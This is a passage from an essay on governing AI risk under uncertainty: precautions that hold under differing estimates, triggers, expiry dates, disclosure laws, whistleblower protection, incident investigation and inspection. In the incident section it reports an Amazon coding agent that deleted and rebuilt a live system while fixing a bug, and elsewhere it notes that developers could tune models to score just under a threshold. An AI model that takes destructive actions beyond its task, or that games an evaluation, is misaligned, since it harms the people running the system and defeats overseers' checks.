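| Switch to the new method | 5 | 5 | 105 |
| Use both together | 6 | 6 | 6 |

Using both methods has a lower expected loss than keeping only the old one if the old one has more than a 6 per cent chance of failing. It also has a lower expected loss than relying only on the new one if the new one has more than a 1 per cent chance of failing. Two people who put the old method's chance of failing at 10 per cent and 60 per cent can therefore agree to use both without settling which estimate is right.

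NCSC's *Cryptographic agility* recommends designing systems so that their owners can replace the cryptography easily. This helps if the secret weakness is serious, if the lattice attack improves, or if a quantum computer arrives early. It also makes a wrong choice of replacement easier to recover from. But Soghoian worries that panic will lead to a rushed upgrade that takes important systems offline. Under the decision rule, that kind of added danger counts against a precaution.

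Similar measures exist for other AI risks. Companies that sell synthetic DNA can screen orders for dangerous sequences, which helps against both a novice with a chatbot and a skilled terrorist with no AI. In the missile gap, the equivalent was to make American bombers and missiles harder to destroy, instead of buying enough new ones to match 500 Soviet missiles that did not exist.

Sellers can abuse this argument too, because almost any product is useful under some estimate. Otto quotes the chief security officer of Keyfactor, which sells tools for managing encryption, calling the NSA's alert "yet another wake-up call". The advice may be sound, but a buyer should ask under which estimates the purchase would waste money. A vendor who cannot name any such estimate has probably not compared the product with the alternatives.

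### Triggers, reversible steps and expiry dates

A government can also decide in advance how it will respond to a given test result. The United States could have tied part of its missile programme to the number of Soviet launchers its satellites confirmed, rather than to forecasts. Such a rule discourages exaggeration, because an alarming speech does not change the measurement.

The trigger has to come early enough to leave time for a response. Suppose that a model's score on a test of dangerous skills rises by 2 points a month, that the developer tests it every 3 months, and that new safeguards take 4 months to build. Between the last reassuring test and the day the safeguards are ready, the score could rise by:

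2 × (3 + 4) = 14 points

The rule should therefore take effect at least 14 points below the dangerous level, or 28 points below it if the pace of progress doubles. Barnett and Thiergart doubt that such a margin is reliable, because a dangerous ability might appear before the warning signs or together with them. Better tools can also raise a model's score suddenly, as they did with GPT-4 Turbo, and a jump that large would exceed a 14-point margin. A wider margin would allow for more of these jumps but would also require safeguards for more models that do not need them.

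A trigger also fails if nobody checks whether its condition has been met. In September 1962, a rule to act on photographs of missiles in Cuba would not have led to action, because officials had routed reconnaissance aircraft away from the sites. A missing or outdated test should therefore prompt a new test and never count as a pass.

At present, developers mostly set the threshold, which gives them considerable power. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* contrasts this with the view of Chauncey Starr, a nuclear engineer who helped found the study of technological risk, that experts should measure a danger and leave society to decide how much of it to accept. For nuclear power, he suggested an upper limit of about one death a year for every 10,000 people, roughly the ordinary risk of daily life.

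A 1 in 10,000 chance of human extinction from AI each year would put everyone at that limit. A forecaster who puts the chance at 1 per cent a year thinks the world is a hundred times over it. The comparison counts only people now alive, so anyone who also cares about future generations would want a lower limit. Starr's division of labour would stop a company from both estimating a risk and declaring it acceptable, though it would not make the risk easier to measure. Developers could still lobby over a public threshold or train their models to score just below it.

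Officials can correct a mistake more easily if the step they took is reversible. A company that delays a release can end the delay in a day, but it cannot recall a model once thousands of people have downloaded it. This favours staged access when the evidence is unclear, as when Anthropic gave Mythos to selected organisations first. However, a delay can continue after it has served its purpose, especially if it keeps a competitor out of the market.

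Expiry dates make people look at the evidence again. Congress set no expiry date when it authorised war against Iraq in October 2002, and the authorisation stayed in law for more than twenty years. If it had expired in mid-March 2003, members would have had to vote again after hearing that inspectors had found no revived nuclear programme. Legislators may still renew such laws out of habit, or let one lapse just before it is needed. Congress could reduce both risks by requiring a new estimate, with its dissents, before each vote. California's act has a milder requirement that a state department advise every year from 2027 on whether the act's definitions need updating.

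### What companies must disclose, and who may speak up

SB 53 requires large developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks and, when they release a new frontier model, summaries of their risk assessments. It also forbids materially false or misleading statements about those risks, unless the developer made them in good faith and had reasonable grounds. Under this wording, a company that knowingly overstated a model's danger to impress customers or frighten legislators could break the law, just as one that hid a danger could.

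New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, imposes similar duties and creates a state office to oversee them. It is due to take effect on 1 January 2027.

Disclosure would have done the most good in October 2002, when the US government published the alarming parts of the Iraq estimate and withheld forty caveats and dissents. AI companies could do the same by claiming that their doubts are commercial secrets. SB 53 lets them remove trade secrets and security details from published documents, but they must describe the kind of material they removed. They must also keep the full text for five years, though this protects the public only if someone with the legal power to see it asks for it.

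Employees may know about an omission long before a regulator does. California's act bars developers from punishing staff who report a serious danger to the authorities, and it requires large developers to provide an anonymous internal channel. But the protection covers only employees whose job is to assess or manage the most serious risks. An engineer on another team who noticed that a dangerous test had disappeared from a report might not qualify, and a company could shrink the protected group by changing job descriptions.

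Two CIA analysts who questioned Curveball lost their positions, so protecting dissenters might have encouraged others to object sooner. That protection would need to include a way to report secret material to someone cleared to read it. Members of Congress who had heard about the dispute over Iraq's aluminium tubes in secret briefings could not mention it in public.

Investigators should protect an informant from dismissal, but they should also check the claim and what the informant might gain from it. Curveball was also an insider with a dramatic story about a hidden programme, and his story was false.

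### Finding out what happened in an incident

Testing a model before release reveals little about what happens when busy staff use it with old software. Bollinger and colleagues call this gap the central problem in detecting a loss of control. They give the example of an AI coding agent at Amazon that was asked to fix a routine bug in December 2025. It deleted and rebuilt a live system, causing a 13-hour outage. Amazon has blamed the outage on an employee who had set the agent's permissions incorrectly.

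Both accounts can be true, and they suggest different remedies. If the permissions were the problem, Amazon should restrict what its agents can touch. If the agent also ignored a safer way to fix the bug, other companies that use it need to know. An investigator would need the agent's instructions, permissions and full record of actions, and would then repeat the task to see how often the same thing happened. Asking for such records in 2023 would have shown at once that the story of a US Air Force drone killing its operator in a simulation was false, because no simulation had been run.

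California's SB 53 gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger. New York allows 72 hours, and the European code allows two to 15 days depending on the harm. Under all three, the company still writes the report and holds the evidence. Aviation is a better model because accident investigators in many countries can seize records and are separate from both the airline and the regulator that licensed it.

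Public incident registers have a different weakness. They can fill up with events that caused no harm. In July 2026 Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reported an attack that significantly weakened HAWK, a proposed signature scheme, and another on a reduced version of the AES cipher. Neither attack affected any system in use. An AI-written entry in the OECD's register, *Anthropic's Claude AI Uncovers Cryptographic Vulnerabilities, Raising Security Concerns* (2026), classed the work as a "hazard" because it suggested that AI and future quantum computers could break Bitcoin's cryptography.

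Bitcoin does not use HAWK, so a weakness in HAWK is no evidence about Bitcoin. Finding the flaw before anyone relied on HAWK was also a success for the people who test proposed schemes. A count of the register's entries would still include it as one more danger from AI. Registers should list harm, near misses and research findings separately, and a person should check each entry before anyone uses the totals.

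Who funds this work matters as much as who funds laboratory tests. Bollinger and colleagues consider steady funding from outside the industry the most useful single step towards independent monitoring. Those funders can also be biased. A charity that fears an AI catastrophe may reward monitors who find signs of one, so a monitoring body should take money from funders who disagree about the risk and report the months in which it finds nothing.

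### Checking a rival state

No national law gives inspectors access to another country's laboratories. The 1972 convention against biological weapons had no inspection system, and the Soviet Union ran a secret weapons programme for years after signing it. British and American experts visited four of its institutes in January 1991. Their hosts still denied that the programme existed, but the visitors left convinced that it was real.

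Governments that wanted to limit dangerous AI work could each start by declaring their large data centres and the number of advanced chips in them, and letting inspectors compare the declaration with deliveries and electricity use. Inspectors could also run agreed tests on a model inside a guarded building, without either side taking a copy away.

Such inspections would catch a large violation more easily than a small one. Suppose a country declares 50 data centres and inspectors visit ten, chosen at random. If the country is doing forbidden work in just one, the inspectors have a 20 per cent chance of visiting it. If it is using five, they have about a 69 per cent chance of visiting at least one. They would still have to recognise the forbidden work, which may look much like any other computing. Random visits to declared sites would also never find an undeclared one.

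Inspections would have been useful against both kinds of error in the weapons cases. They could have exposed the Soviet biological programme earlier, and before the invasion of Iraq they were already weakening the case that it had hidden weapons. But states can also misuse inspections. According to press reports in 1999, American intelligence had used UN inspections in Iraq as cover for eavesdropping on Saddam Hussein's government, which made Iraq's complaints about spying harder to dismiss. A country with valuable AI models would also fear spying, so inspectors would need tools that reveal whether a limit has been broken and very little else.

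No such system exists for AI. Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, proposed a "Manchester Compact" on 30 November 2026 that would cover human oversight of AI, disclosure of risks and incidents, and independent checks. Britain plans to seek agreement on it during its presidency of the G20 group of large economies in 2027. Governments would still have to decide who carries out the checks and whether a state can refuse them.
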